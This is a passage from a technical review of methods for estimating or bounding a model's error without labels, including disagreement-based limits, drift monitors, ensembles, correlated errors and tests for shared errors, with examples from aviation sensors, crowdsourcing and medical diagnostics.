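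With the true answers in place of the critic's, the formula without the allowance would give the model's exact error on new data. The limit therefore holds as long as the true answers don't produce a larger difference than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the limit itself. Unlabelled data can't prove that the assumption holds, but they can give some warning that it may not. When the critic had too few features to work with, which can make the limit too low, it trained much more slowly. Rosenfeld and Garg turn this into a score that roughly tracks how tight the limit is, though they admit it is imperfect.

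They evaluated the method on 11 image datasets with known labels.

| Method | Average distance from the true error (points) | Cases where the true error was within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critic using all internal features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic using the class scores | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Critic using the class scores, no sampling allowance | 8.3 | 75.6% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30.0% |

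Thresholded confidence was closer on average, but it understated the error in 70% of cases. A cautious user would prefer the critic, but would often reject a model that is fine.

The table leaves out models trained with domain-adversarial training, which makes a model's internal representations of old and new data similar. This suppresses the differences that the critic relies on. For these models, the limit based on class scores held in only 75% of cases, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected.

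A poorly trained critic also makes the limit too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that Rosenfeld and Garg's training loss can miss the largest possible disagreement when there are more than two classes. To maximise the difference in the formula, the critic should disagree with the model on every kind of item that is more common in the new data than in the old. With ten classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss makes even an ideal critic agree on a kind of item unless it is at least 1.8 times as common in the new data as in the old.

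Marchant and colleagues' corrected loss produced the larger disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. Even so, when users chose a very small risk of exceeding the limit, the true error exceeded it more often than the chosen rate.

If old and new data overlap, the critic may also disagree with the model on old items, which makes the limit needlessly high. To avoid this, *ODD* (2025) trains the critic to agree with the model where the data overlap and to disagree only on unfamiliar items. On artificial two-dimensional data, this brought the limit closer to the true error.

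### Monitors that raise a flag

A monitor can report that a model has probably got worse without calculating its error rate. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced the Detectron, which needs the model, its labelled training data, some unused old items and a batch of as few as ten new items. It trains a series of classifiers to fit the training data while disagreeing with the model on as many new items as possible. Getting one more training item right counts for more than disagreeing on the whole batch, so the classifiers disagree only where the training data allow it. The Detectron then repeats this with a batch of the unused old items, and raises a flag if the classifiers disagreed with the model significantly more on the new batch.

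*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor that needs no training data after deployment, which matters when those data are patient records. The last layer of its network learns a range of plausible outputs instead of a single one. For each batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of answers from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's normal answers. It first does this for many batches of old data. It then flags a new batch if its value is among the highest 10% of the old values, so it falsely flags about one unchanged batch in ten.

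Nguyen and colleagues compared the two monitors on three datasets where the model's accuracy had fallen, with the permitted false-alarm rate set at 10%. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm with batches of 10, 20 and 50 items.

| New data | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 24%, 57%, 82% | 38%, 25%, 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 37%, 54%, 83% | 40%, 45%, 74% |
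| Tissue slides from another hospital | 97%, 100%, 96% | 89%, 93%, 99% |

Both monitors detected the change in the tissue slides almost every time, but they often missed changes in small batches from the other two datasets. D3M's results for heart patients also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 33 percentage points. A 10% false-alarm rate is high if deterioration is rare. If one batch in 20 comes from changed data and D3M detects 40% of those, only about 17% of its flags are correct.

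A useful monitor should also avoid raising flags when the data change without hurting the model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Its performance barely fell on later records, and D3M raised few flags. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the new data, performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the best alternatives.

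Marchant and colleagues' corrected loss also improves the Detectron. In a test with five levels of heart disease, the chance that a changed batch scored higher than an unchanged one rose from 82% to 91% with 10 patients, and from 91% to 98% with 20.

Both monitors assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. If doctors redefine a disease, the correct answers change but the patients' data do not, so neither monitor can detect the change. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that a change in the inputs is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without labels.

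*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of whether an updated model is worse than the version it replaces. An update can change accuracy only on items where the two versions give different answers. If they differ on 1% of the live traffic, the update can't have lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, however correlated their errors are. The method approves the update without labels if the disagreement rate is below the permitted loss, and otherwise requires labels only for the items where the versions disagree. This saves a lot of labeling, because the two versions typically agree on 80% to 99.9% of the traffic, but it doesn't show whether both are failing.

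### Self-training ensembles

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, also try to find the individual items that a model gets wrong. Their method has four steps.

1. Train an ensemble on the labelled old data.
2. Mark every new item on which the ensemble's majority answer differs from the model's.
3. Give the marked items the majority answer as a provisional label, and train a new ensemble that includes them.
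4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The share of items left unmarked at the end is the model's estimated accuracy.

Retraining helps because the next ensemble learns about the new data from the correct provisional labels, so it can find errors that the first one missed. On 59 image and text tasks, the method was more accurate overall than the alternatives that Chen and colleagues tried. On the wildlife pictures, where agreement-on-the-line does not hold, its estimation error was at least 70% smaller than that of the alternatives.

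Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate if the ensemble is right where the model is right, keeps disagreeing with the model on items already marked, and is either right or divided on the model's remaining errors. Small departures from these conditions can matter. Suppose the method marks an item when less than 80% of the ensemble agrees with the model. If the ensemble's members are wrong on an average of 2% of the items that the model gets right, the method could wrongly mark up to 10% of those items. When nearly all the members repeat the model's mistake, the method makes the opposite error, leaving the item unmarked and counting it as correct.

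### Which assumptions unlabelled data can refute

Unlabelled data can refute an assumption only if that assumption implies something about the models' answers alone. Most assumptions in this section are about how those answers relate to the unknown correct answers.

| Method | Assumption | Can unlabelled data refute it? | How the method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two runs | The runs' vote shares match the true label frequencies on new data | No | Runs agree on wrong answers, and the estimated error is too low |
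| Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement | Partly: scattered agreement rates are a warning, but a clear line can have the wrong slope | The estimate can be several points off |
| Critic's error limit | The true answers don't produce a larger difference than the critic's | Partly: slow training of the critic is a warning, and a better critic can show that the first one stopped short | The limit is too low if the critic is weak or the features hide the shift |
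| Detectron and D3M | Correct answers for given inputs stay the same, and lost accuracy makes disagreement easier | No | They miss changes in the correct answers and often miss shifts in small batches |
| Self-training ensemble | The ensemble is right where the model is right, and right or divided where it is wrong | No | Errors that the ensemble repeats count as correct answers |
| Comparing an update with the old version | None about errors | Nothing to refute | Both versions may be failing |

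## How shared errors make the wrong member look unreliable

An Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and no longer provides enough lift. The flight computers have no separate record of the true angle, so the three sensors are like three ensemble members evaluated without labels.

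On 27 November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. David and Sartorius (2011), who work at the French accident authority BEA, describe its investigation in *Hands across the sea*. Three days before the flight, maintenance workers had rinsed the plane without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them, froze in cruise, and stuck both at about 4 degrees. The crew later slowed the plane to demonstrate its automatic protections against stalling. The protections never activated, because both frozen sensors still indicated a safe angle. The third sensor worked and triggered a stall warning, but the crew lost control during the recovery.

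Albright quotes BEA's finding that the monitoring system didn't warn the crew of the blockage, which affected both sensors at almost the same time and at almost the same angle. David and Sartorius don't mention whether the computers rejected the third sensor's data. In *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, a pilot on an internet forum claims that they did, by two votes to one (vilas, 2015), but this is weak evidence. The mechanism is clearer in a 2014 incident, in which a flight control computer rejected the data from the one sensor that wasn't frozen because they differed from the other two sensors' data (*A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*).

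### Two copies and one good member

The three-member formula has the same problem. Suppose two members are identical copies with 60% accuracy, and a third has 90% accuracy and makes independent errors. Their reliabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Pair | Agreement rate | C |
|---|---|---|
| The two copies | 100% | 1 |
| Either copy and the good member | 58% | 0.16 |

For each copy, the formula gives θ² = 1 × 0.16/0.16 = 1, so the estimated accuracy is 100%. For the good member, it gives θ² = 0.16 × 0.16/1 = 0.0256, so θ = 0.16 and the estimated accuracy is 58%.

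The algebra is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the members make independent errors. Under that assumption, two members that beat chance can agree on every item only if both are always right. The good member would then be right only when it agrees with the copies, which is 58% of the time.

Other methods make the same mistake. The copies always determine the majority answer, so the good member disagrees with it on 42% of the items and the copies never do. If Dawid and Skene's alternation starts from the majority, it scores the copies at 100% and stops. More data only make the wrong result look more certain. With 1,000 items, the 95% interval for the good member runs from 55% to 61%, so even a cautious rule that requires 80% flags it and passes both copies.

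### How little overlap it takes

The two weak members don't have to be identical. In the next table, each is still 60% accurate, but the share of items that both get wrong varies from 0% to the maximum of 40%. The good member's errors remain independent of theirs.

| Items both weak members get wrong | Error correlation ρ | Agreement between them | Estimate for each weak member | Estimate for the good member |
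|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.67 | 20% | no solution | no solution |
| 16% (independent) | 0 | 52% | 60% | 90% |
| 17% | 0.04 | 54% | 64% | 78% |
| 19% | 0.125 | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| 22% | 0.25 | 64% | 76% | 65% |
| 28% | 0.5 | 76% | 86% | 61% |
| 40% (complete) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 58% |

One extra joint error by the weak members per hundred items lowers the good member's estimated accuracy below an 80% requirement. The ranking reverses at a correlation of 0.125, where the weak members agree with each other as often as with the good member. An observer would see nothing wrong with the estimates in any row from 17% to 28%. The formula gives impossible values only when the weak members err together clearly less often than independent members would.

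If the weak members have reliability w and the good member has reliability s, the ranking reverses when

ρ > w(s − w)/(1 − w²).

For a good member with 90% accuracy, this threshold is 0.07 if the weak members are 55% accurate, 0.2 if they are 75% accurate and 0.14 if they are 85% accurate. It is never higher than 0.2, so a larger correlation always reverses the ranking. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between language models' answers to false claims, but the threshold doesn't apply directly to such models because its calculation is based on a good member that shares none of the others' errors.

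Adding good members doesn't always help. Suppose the panel consists of the two copies and seven independent members with 90% accuracy. Bonald and Combes's triangular estimation estimates each member's accuracy from the pair of other members with the most extreme C value. For every good member, that pair is the two copies, with a C value of 1, so all seven get an estimate of 58%. For each copy, the pair is two good members, which gives the correct estimate of 60%. The seven better members therefore rank below the two copies.

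A simpler method, flagging the members that disagree most with the panel's majority vote, identifies the copies here. That vote is right on 99% of the items. The copies disagree with it on about 39% of the items, compared with about 10% for each good member.

### The limits on joint errors

The first section gave the rate at which two members err together as e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)). This is just the definition of a correlation (the covariance of the two error indicators divided by the product of their standard deviations), solved for the joint error rate. The error rates alone also limit the overlap:

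max(0, e₁ + e₂ − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(e₁, e₂).

Two members can't err together more often than the more accurate one errs. If their error rates add up to more than 100%, they must err together on at least the excess. The rates can add up to that much on one kind of item even if both members do well overall. The models that Gorbett and colleagues tested tended to answer yes, and on false claims the two error rates added up to more than 100% for just over half of the pairs.

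Because of the upper limit, ρ can reach 1 only if both members have the same error rate. For members with error rates of 10% and 5%, the highest possible ρ is 0.69, which occurs when the first member repeats every error the second makes. A correlation of 0.69 therefore means complete overlap for this pair but not for two members with equal error rates. For this reason, Gorbett and colleagues also report each correlation as a share of its maximum.

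The value of using one member to check another depends mainly on the share of the better member's errors on which the two disagree. This share is 1 − P(both wrong)/min(e₁, e₂). For the pair with error rates of 10% and 5%, it is 90% if their errors are independent and about 51% if the error correlation ρ is 0.3.

Choosing a partner whose errors are less correlated with the better member's may not improve this. Suppose we replace the partner that has a 10% error rate and a ρ of 0.3 with one that has a 30% error rate and a ρ of 0.1. Both partners err together with the better member on about 2.5% of the items, so each exposes only about half of the better member's errors. The new partner's higher error rate offsets its lower correlation.

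### Shared errors without copying

Members can share errors even if they have never copied each other or learned from the same data, because some items are harder than others. Let q be the probability that a member gets a particular item wrong, and suppose that two members have the same q on each item and err independently given that item. They both get it wrong with probability q². The average of q² over all items is the square of the average plus the variance, so

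P(both wrong) = e² + Var(q)

ρ = Var(q)/(e(1 − e)),

where e is the average of q. The software researchers Eckhardt and Lee derived the first relation for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The errors are independent only if all items are equally hard.

Ordinary differences in item difficulty can be enough to reverse the earlier ranking. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and the two weak members are each wrong on 20% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, so each is still 60% accurate. If their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 4% of the easy items and 36% of the hard ones. That is 20% overall, instead of the 16% expected if their errors were independent across all items, so ρ is 0.17. If the good member is wrong on 10% of each half, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 72% for each weak member and 68% for the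 good one.

The good member will probably find the hard items harder too. If it gets 5% of the easy items and 15% of the hard ones wrong, all three pairs agree on 60% of the items. The formula then estimates that all three members are 72% accurate, even though the good member's accuracy is 90% and the other two members' is 60%.

Repeated answers from one language model are a pure case of this. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, treat such answers as independent given the item, so ρ measures only how much the model's chance of success varies between items. They tested 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30 copies, which had to answer before giving reasons. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time and a vote among five copies 34.1%, although at least one of 30 copies was right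 on 54.4% of the problems. As a team grows, its vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem, so when that answer is wrong, adding copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked the models for rough estimates of quantities, counting an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten. Averaging the estimates of 30 copies of a model raised accuracy only to 33.4%, from 31.6% for one copy. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model's copies shared on each item, which averaging cannot remove.

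### How many votes a correlated panel is worth

The effective number of votes expresses this loss as a panel size. By Afrin and Shihab's earlier formula, the average error of k members has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, because the sum of the errors has k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. The average of m uncorrelated members has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, m approaches 1/ρ. This is a ceiling that no number of additional members with the same correlation can exceed.

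| ρ | 3 members | 9 members | 100 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from nine members to 100 adds less than one effective vote. Reducing the correlation among nine members from 0.3 to 0.1 adds more effective votes than adding any number of members at 0.3.

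Estimates of individual members can be wrong even when the effective number is high. Afrin and Shihab extend the formula to members whose errors have different variances. For the panel of two copies and seven good members, their version gives 6.3 effective votes out of nine, yet triangular estimation ranks all seven good members below the copies. The results differ because triangular estimation relies on the most extreme pair, while the effective number depends on the average across the whole panel.

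The effective number also doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose three members are each wrong on 20% of the items and every pair is wrong together on 4%. All the correlations are zero, so the panel has three effective votes. If the three are never all wrong on the same item, the pairs' joint errors fall on different items and the majority is wrong on 12%. If the pairs' joint errors all fall on the same items, the majority is wrong on only 4%. Afrin and Shihab note that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole panel fails together.

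### How many colluding members an observer can tolerate

Members can also share errors deliberately, as when online workers coordinate false ratings of a product. The number of colluders an observer can tolerate depends on what the honest members are like.

The simplest case is a panel of n members in which honest members are always right and at most t members collude. If at least t + 1 members give the same answer, at least one of them is honest, so the answer is right. When n ≥ 2t + 1, at least t + 1 members are honest, so the right answer always gets at least t + 1 votes. The observer can then reconstruct the answer key and identify every member that gave a wrong answer. This works for five members with two colluders. With four members, two colluders can oppose the two honest members on every item, and the observer cannot tell from the answers which pair is honest.

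If honest members make mistakes, a majority of honest members no longer guarantees a correct vote. Suppose five honest members are independent and 60% accurate, and four colluders always give the wrong answer. The majority vote is right only when all five honest members are right, which happens on about 8% of items.

The agreement rates still determine every member's reliability in this case, apart from the label swap, which reverses every sign. Assuming that most members beat chance gives the right signs, but assuming that the average reliability is positive doesn't, because the colluders' reliabilities of −1 outweigh the honest members' 0.2.

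*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a subtler form of collusion, in which dishonest raters behave exactly like honest ones except that they have shuffled the items. They agree with each other as often as the honest raters do, but on false ratings. If the honest raters are a minority, the observer can't tell which group is which without personally rating a few items.

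Kleindessner and Awasthi's method can handle arbitrary collusion among almost half of the members. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, point out that its guarantee requires most members to answer most items. Ma and Olshevsky's method works with sparser data.

1. Start with a guess for each member's reliability.
2. For each member, divide its C value with every peer by that peer's estimated reliability. If both follow the independent-error model and the peer's estimate is right, the result is the member's own reliability.
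3. Discard up to F of the highest results and F of the lowest, and average the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new reliabilities until they settle.

The third step would correct the error in the nine-member panel. When the estimates are near the correct solution, comparing a copy with any of the seven good members gives it a reliability of 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, while comparing it with the other copy gives 1/0.2 = 5. With F = 1, the method discards the 5 and keeps the correct value, 0.2.

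Ma and Olshevsky prove that the method recovers the honest members' reliabilities if and only if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member who shares items with at least 2F + 1 members outside that group. Here F is the largest number of colluders with whom any one member shares items. If every member shares items with every other, F can be at most about a quarter of a large panel. The method therefore tolerates fewer colluders than Kleindessner and Awasthi's, but it works on sparse data. In tests against twelve other methods, it did best on real datasets to which Ma and Olshevsky had added corrupted workers.

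*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) tolerates far more colluders because it assumes that they see the items but not the honest members' answers. Colluders may coordinate with each other in any way, but given the true labels, their answers are independent of the honest members' answers. With K possible labels, an honest member's agreement rates with all the others then follow a pattern described by K² numbers. The colluders' agreement rates with each other need not follow such a pattern, so the method splits the members into two groups by how well they fit it.

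For this to work, the number of honest members must exceed K². On yes-or-no questions, that means at least five honest members, even in a panel of 100. But the split doesn't show which group is honest. To tell, the observer needs one member known to be honest or must assume that most members are. Under that assumption, the limit of one half applies again.

| Method | Colluders tolerated | Assumptions about honest members | Other requirements |
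|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | Fewer than half | Always right | A known maximum number of colluders |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | Almost half | Independent errors, with one fixed accuracy per member | Most members answer most items |
| Ma and Olshevsky | Up to F among any member's peers | Independent errors, with one fixed accuracy per member, better than chance | A robust network of shared items |
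| Traganitis and Giannakis | All but K² + 1 | Independent errors within each label, better than chance, not duplicates of each other | Colluders can't see honest answers, and one member is known to be honest |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | More than half | Independent errors, and roughly the same ranking of items as the observer's | A few ratings by the observer |

None of these methods allows honest members to share errors, and the first allows them no errors at all. So the methods can't be relied on for a panel of language models that make the same mistakes without colluding. If most of the panel shares a weakness, a model without it looks like the outlier.

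### Errors common to all members

Shared errors are hardest to notice when they affect the whole panel. Suppose that 20% of the items on a yes-or-no test are trick questions, where the answer that seems right is wrong. Eight members each give the seemingly right answer 90% of the time, independently. Each one's true accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. A ninth member answers 90% of the trick questions and 90% of the other questions correctly.

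| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight ordinary members | 74% | 90% |
| The ninth member | 90% | 74% |

The estimates are exactly reversed. With an 80% requirement, the observer would flag the only member that meets it. If the trick questions are spread evenly over both labels, all nine members' errors are independent within each label when measured against the seemingly right answers. The independent-error model therefore fits every pattern of answers perfectly, and neither more items nor more ordinary members would reveal the mistake.

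Numerical scores have the same limitation. Afrin and Shihab proved that neither the judges' scores nor the disagreement between them can reveal an error that all the judges share.

A shared error matters most when somebody uses the scores to choose between responses. If every judge overrates all responses to a question by the same amount, the best response still scores highest. But if the error differs between responses, choosing the highest score favours those the whole panel overrates.

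For well-behaved errors, such as normally distributed ones with mean zero, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average score of the highest-scoring of K responses exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, where v is the error variance of the average score. The two nine-judge panels discussed earlier had the same expected disagreement of 0.089 but error variances of 0.91 and 0.011. With 100 responses to choose from, the limit is 2.9 points for the first panel and 0.3 for the second.

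Comparing the panel with a single stronger judge doesn't show whether the members share an error either. If the observer treats that judge's scores as the true quality, the judge's random errors appear in the estimated error of every member. Afrin and Shihab show that these errors look exactly like an error common to the whole panel.

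## Testing for shared errors without labels

Three members leave no equation over to check whether their errors are independent, but a fourth member makes independence testable. If all four make independent errors, each C value is the product of two reliabilities, so C₁₂ times C₃₄ equals θ₁θ₂θ₃θ₄. The other two ways of splitting four members into pairs give the same result:

C₁₂C₃₄ = C₁₃C₂₄ = C₁₄C₂₃.

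An observer can calculate all three products without labels. If they differ by more than sampling error can explain, the errors are not independent. For members that favour one answer, the same equalities hold with covariances in place of C values. The test grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's work on measuring intelligence with several similar tasks. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (Wermuth and Marchetti, 2013) shows that it applies to binary answers as well as to normally distributed scores.

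The trio in the last section had two identical members with 60% accuracy and one independent member with 90%. We now add a second independent member with 90% accuracy, and number the copies 1 and 2 and the good members 3 and 4. C is 1 for the two copies, 0.64 for the two good members, and 0.16 for every mixed pair.

| Pairs | Product |
|---|---|
| The two copies; the two good members | 1 × 0.64 = 0.64 |
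| Members 1 and 3; members 2 and 4 | 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256 |
| Members 1 and 4; members 2 and 3 | 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256 |

The first product is 25 times as large as the others, which refutes independence. Milder overlap takes more items to detect. The next table shows how many items are needed for the largest product to exceed one of the others by three standard errors, depending on how often the two weak members err together.

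| Items both weak members get wrong | Agreement between them | Largest product | Other two products | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 54% | 0.05 | 0.026 | about 5,500 |
| 19% | 58% | 0.10 | 0.026 | about 620 |
| 28% | 76% | 0.33 | 0.026 | about 45 |
| 40% (identical) | 100% | 0.64 | 0.026 | about 15 |

The overlap in the first row is enough for the three-member formula to put a good member below 80%. A test of 1,000 items would usually miss that overlap, so the estimates can be wrong even when the test detects no overlap.

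Passing the test doesn't prove independence. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) notes that all three products are also equal when three members depend on one hidden cause and the fourth depends on another, however the two causes are related. So an ensemble could pass even if three members follow the same misleading cue while the fourth follows the truth. The products are also equal if all four follow the cue, as with the trick questions in the last section.

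Failing the test doesn't always prove dependence either. According to *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025), the equalities can fail in nonlinear models even when the answers are independent given the hidden variable. This can't happen if there are only two possible true labels, because two points always lie on a straight line. It can happen with ratings, for example if some judges can only distinguish poor responses from average ones and others can only distinguish average from good.

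An observer can test for independence only by assuming that there are few possible true labels. Wermuth and Marchetti repeat Holland and Rosenbaum's warning that a hidden variable with many levels can never be refuted. If every answer pattern could have its own type of item, with members answering independently within each type, any table of pattern counts would be consistent with independence.

### Two explanations for the same answers

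The products in the example show that the panel divides into two pairs (members 1 and 2; members 3 and 4), but not which pair shares errors.

Suppose we treat the copies' answers as the truth, so the copies are 100% accurate. Members 3 and 4 each agree with the copies on 58% of the items, so each is 58% accurate. The two still agree with each other on 82% of the items, so by the agreement formula they are both wrong on 33%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 17.6%. Members 3 and 4 are now the ones that share errors, and their errors have a correlation of 0.63.

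Here is how the two explanations account for 1,000 items.

| Answers | Items | If the copies are 60% accurate | If the copies are always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 490 | All are right on 486 | All are right on 490 |
| Member 3 differs from the rest | 90 | Member 3 is right on 36 | Member 3 is wrong on 90 |
| Member 4 differs from the rest | 90 | Member 4 is right on 36 | Member 4 is wrong on 90 |
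| Members 3 and 4 agree with each other but not with the copies | 330 | The copies are wrong on 324 | Members 3 and 4 are wrong on 330 |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for every pattern of answers, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. The copies fail an 80% requirement under one explanation, and members 3 and 4 fail it under the other.

The assumptions that resolve the label swap don't rule out either explanation, because every member beats chance and the average reliability is positive under both. Assuming that at most one pair shares errors doesn't help either, since that is also true under both.

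The copies can be imperfect. Suppose that members 1 and 2 repeat the answers of a hidden source, while members 3 and 4 give the true answers, all with occasional independent slips. The source's answers and the truth are interchangeable here. If we call the source's answers the truth, then members 1 and 2 make independent errors, and members 3 and 4 share errors because both repeat something else.

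### Why a poor fit points to the wrong pair

Medical researchers often try to find the dependent pair by fitting the independent-error model and looking for the pair of tests it fits worst. A residual correlation plot shows, for each pair, the observed correlation minus the correlation the fitted model predicts. If the 95% interval for a pair excludes zero, the researcher concludes that those two tests share errors.

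In 2024, Okkaoglu and colleagues checked whether this works by simulating four diagnostic tests. Only tests 1 and 2 had correlated results, and only among patients who had the disease. The researchers varied the number of patients, how common the disease was, the accuracy of the tests and the strength of the correlation, which gave 504 settings with 1,000 datasets each. The table leaves out the 6% of datasets on which the fitting procedure did not converge.

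| Datasets | Flagged tests 1 and 2 (dependent) | Flagged tests 3 and 4 (independent) | Flagged any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.1% | 64.9% | 74.3% |
| 500 patients | 7.2% | 46.6% | 58.5% |
| 5,000 patients | 17.3% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 15.3% | 54.8% | 67.2% |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 9.2% | 74.3% | 81.0% |

The plots were fairly good at showing that something was wrong, but they usually indicated the wrong pair. A stronger correlation made the dependent pair even harder to find. Two common goodness-of-fit statistics did no better, flagging the dependent pair in 10.3% of datasets and the independent one in about 50%.

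The four-member example shows why. As with the trio in the last section, the independent-error model estimates that the copies are perfectly accurate and the good members are 58% accurate. At those accuracies, members 3 and 4 would agree on about 51% of the items if their errors were independent. They actually agree on 82%, so the worst fit is between the two good members. The plot correctly shows the misfit that remains when the model treats the copies as always right.

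Okkaoglu and colleagues describe the same mechanism in a setting where half the patients were sick and all four tests were 90% accurate on both sick and healthy patients. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of patients, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The fitted model predicted 86% agreement for tests 1 and 2 but only 79% for tests 3 and 4. With 2,000 patients, the plots flagged tests 3 and 4 in 99.9% of datasets and tests 1 and 2 in 0.1%.

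The plots worked in another setting, where tests 3 and 4 were 90% accurate and tests 1 and 2 only 60%. Despite their correlated errors, tests 1 and 2 agreed on 64% of the patients, compared with 82% for tests 3 and 4. The model therefore matched the independent pair, tests 3 and 4, its accuracy estimates were unbiased, and the plots flagged only tests 1 and 2. But a researcher can't tell from the plots alone which situation applies, and when the plots work, the estimates don't need correcting.

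Across all settings, the independent-error model overestimated the detection rates of tests 1 and 2 (the share of sick patients each test detected) by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of datasets. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was and how often tests 3 and 4 correctly cleared healthy patients. The 95% intervals for the detection rates of tests 1 and 2 contained the true value only about 18% of the time, and only about 5% of the time with 5,000 patients.

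Researchers can use their knowledge of how the tests work to decide which pair to suspect of sharing errors. In their 2026 follow-up, Okkaoglu and colleagues based one set of simulations on four tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Two detect antibodies and the other two depend on the number of parasites in circulation, so correlations within each pair are plausible.

A researcher who doesn't know which pairs are correlated can include every pairwise correlation and use prior distributions that pull weak ones towards zero. When the researcher knew that only sick patients' results were correlated, this did about as well as knowing the pairs. When both sick and healthy patients' results could be correlated, the estimates were clearly more biased than with the pairs known, and 22% of the models failed to converge.

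Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for correlation even when researchers are unsure it exists, because the more general model loses little precision. Their model assumes that four blood tests may share errors and that a fifth test, a bacterial culture, is independent of them, which the data alone can't establish.

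### Grouping members by hidden source

Users of a large ensemble may not know which members are related. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) try to identify groups of related members from their answers. They assume that each member's answer depends on the truth only through one hidden source, that members with the same source make independent mistakes in repeating it, and that different sources make independent errors.

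1. For each pair of members, take every choice of two others and calculate the three products from the four-member test, using covariances. Add up the gaps between the product that keeps the pair together and the other two.
2. Put members with high scores for each other in the same group.
3. Within each group, treat the source's answers as the truth and estimate how accurately each member repeats them.
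4. Treat the sources as members and estimate their accuracy in the same way.

With only four members, the score can't distinguish the dependent pair. In the example, the copies and the two good members both score 1.23 because both scores are calculated from the same three products. In a larger panel the two pairs get different scores, but the scores don't always point to the dependent pair. The table gives the scores for two panels of nine, built from the same kinds of members.

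| Pair | Two copies and seven good members | Seven copies and two good members |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 25.8 | 1.2 |
| Two good members | 1.2 | 25.8 |
| One of each | 3.7 | 3.7 |

In the first panel, the score correctly singles out the copies, which triangular estimation ranked above the seven good members. In the second, it wrongly singles out the only two members that are good and independent. The score finds a small group that differs from the rest, so it finds the members that share errors only if most of the panel doesn't share them.

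Jaffe and colleagues make this assumption when they argue that most sets of four members will come from four different groups. They prove that the score separates the groups if the groups are equal in size and their members are accurate enough and strongly enough dependent, but the proof guarantees nothing when there are only three groups. In their simulations with 20 classifiers and one dependent group, the method was close to the best possible until the group had six members. Beyond that, it increasingly failed to recover the groups, and its combined answers got worse.

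Some of the method's results on real data come from a competition to detect cancer mutations, where laboratories around the world submitted classifiers. One dataset had 124 classifiers. The table compares the balanced error (100% minus the balanced accuracy) of the combined answers on three datasets.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Independent-error method | Method with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
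| S2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| S3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Giving the independent-error method every classifier's exact accuracy didn't improve its results on any of these datasets. Its remaining disadvantage therefore came from counting related classifiers as separate evidence, not from poor accuracy estimates. The comparison covers only the combined answers, not how well the methods identify failing classifiers.

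### Rejecting impossible solutions

Another approach is to look for members whose errors happen to be independent and ignore the rest. Corrada-Emmanuel solves the independent-error equations for many trios and rejects any trio that yields no solution, complex numbers, or accuracies outside 0% to 100%.

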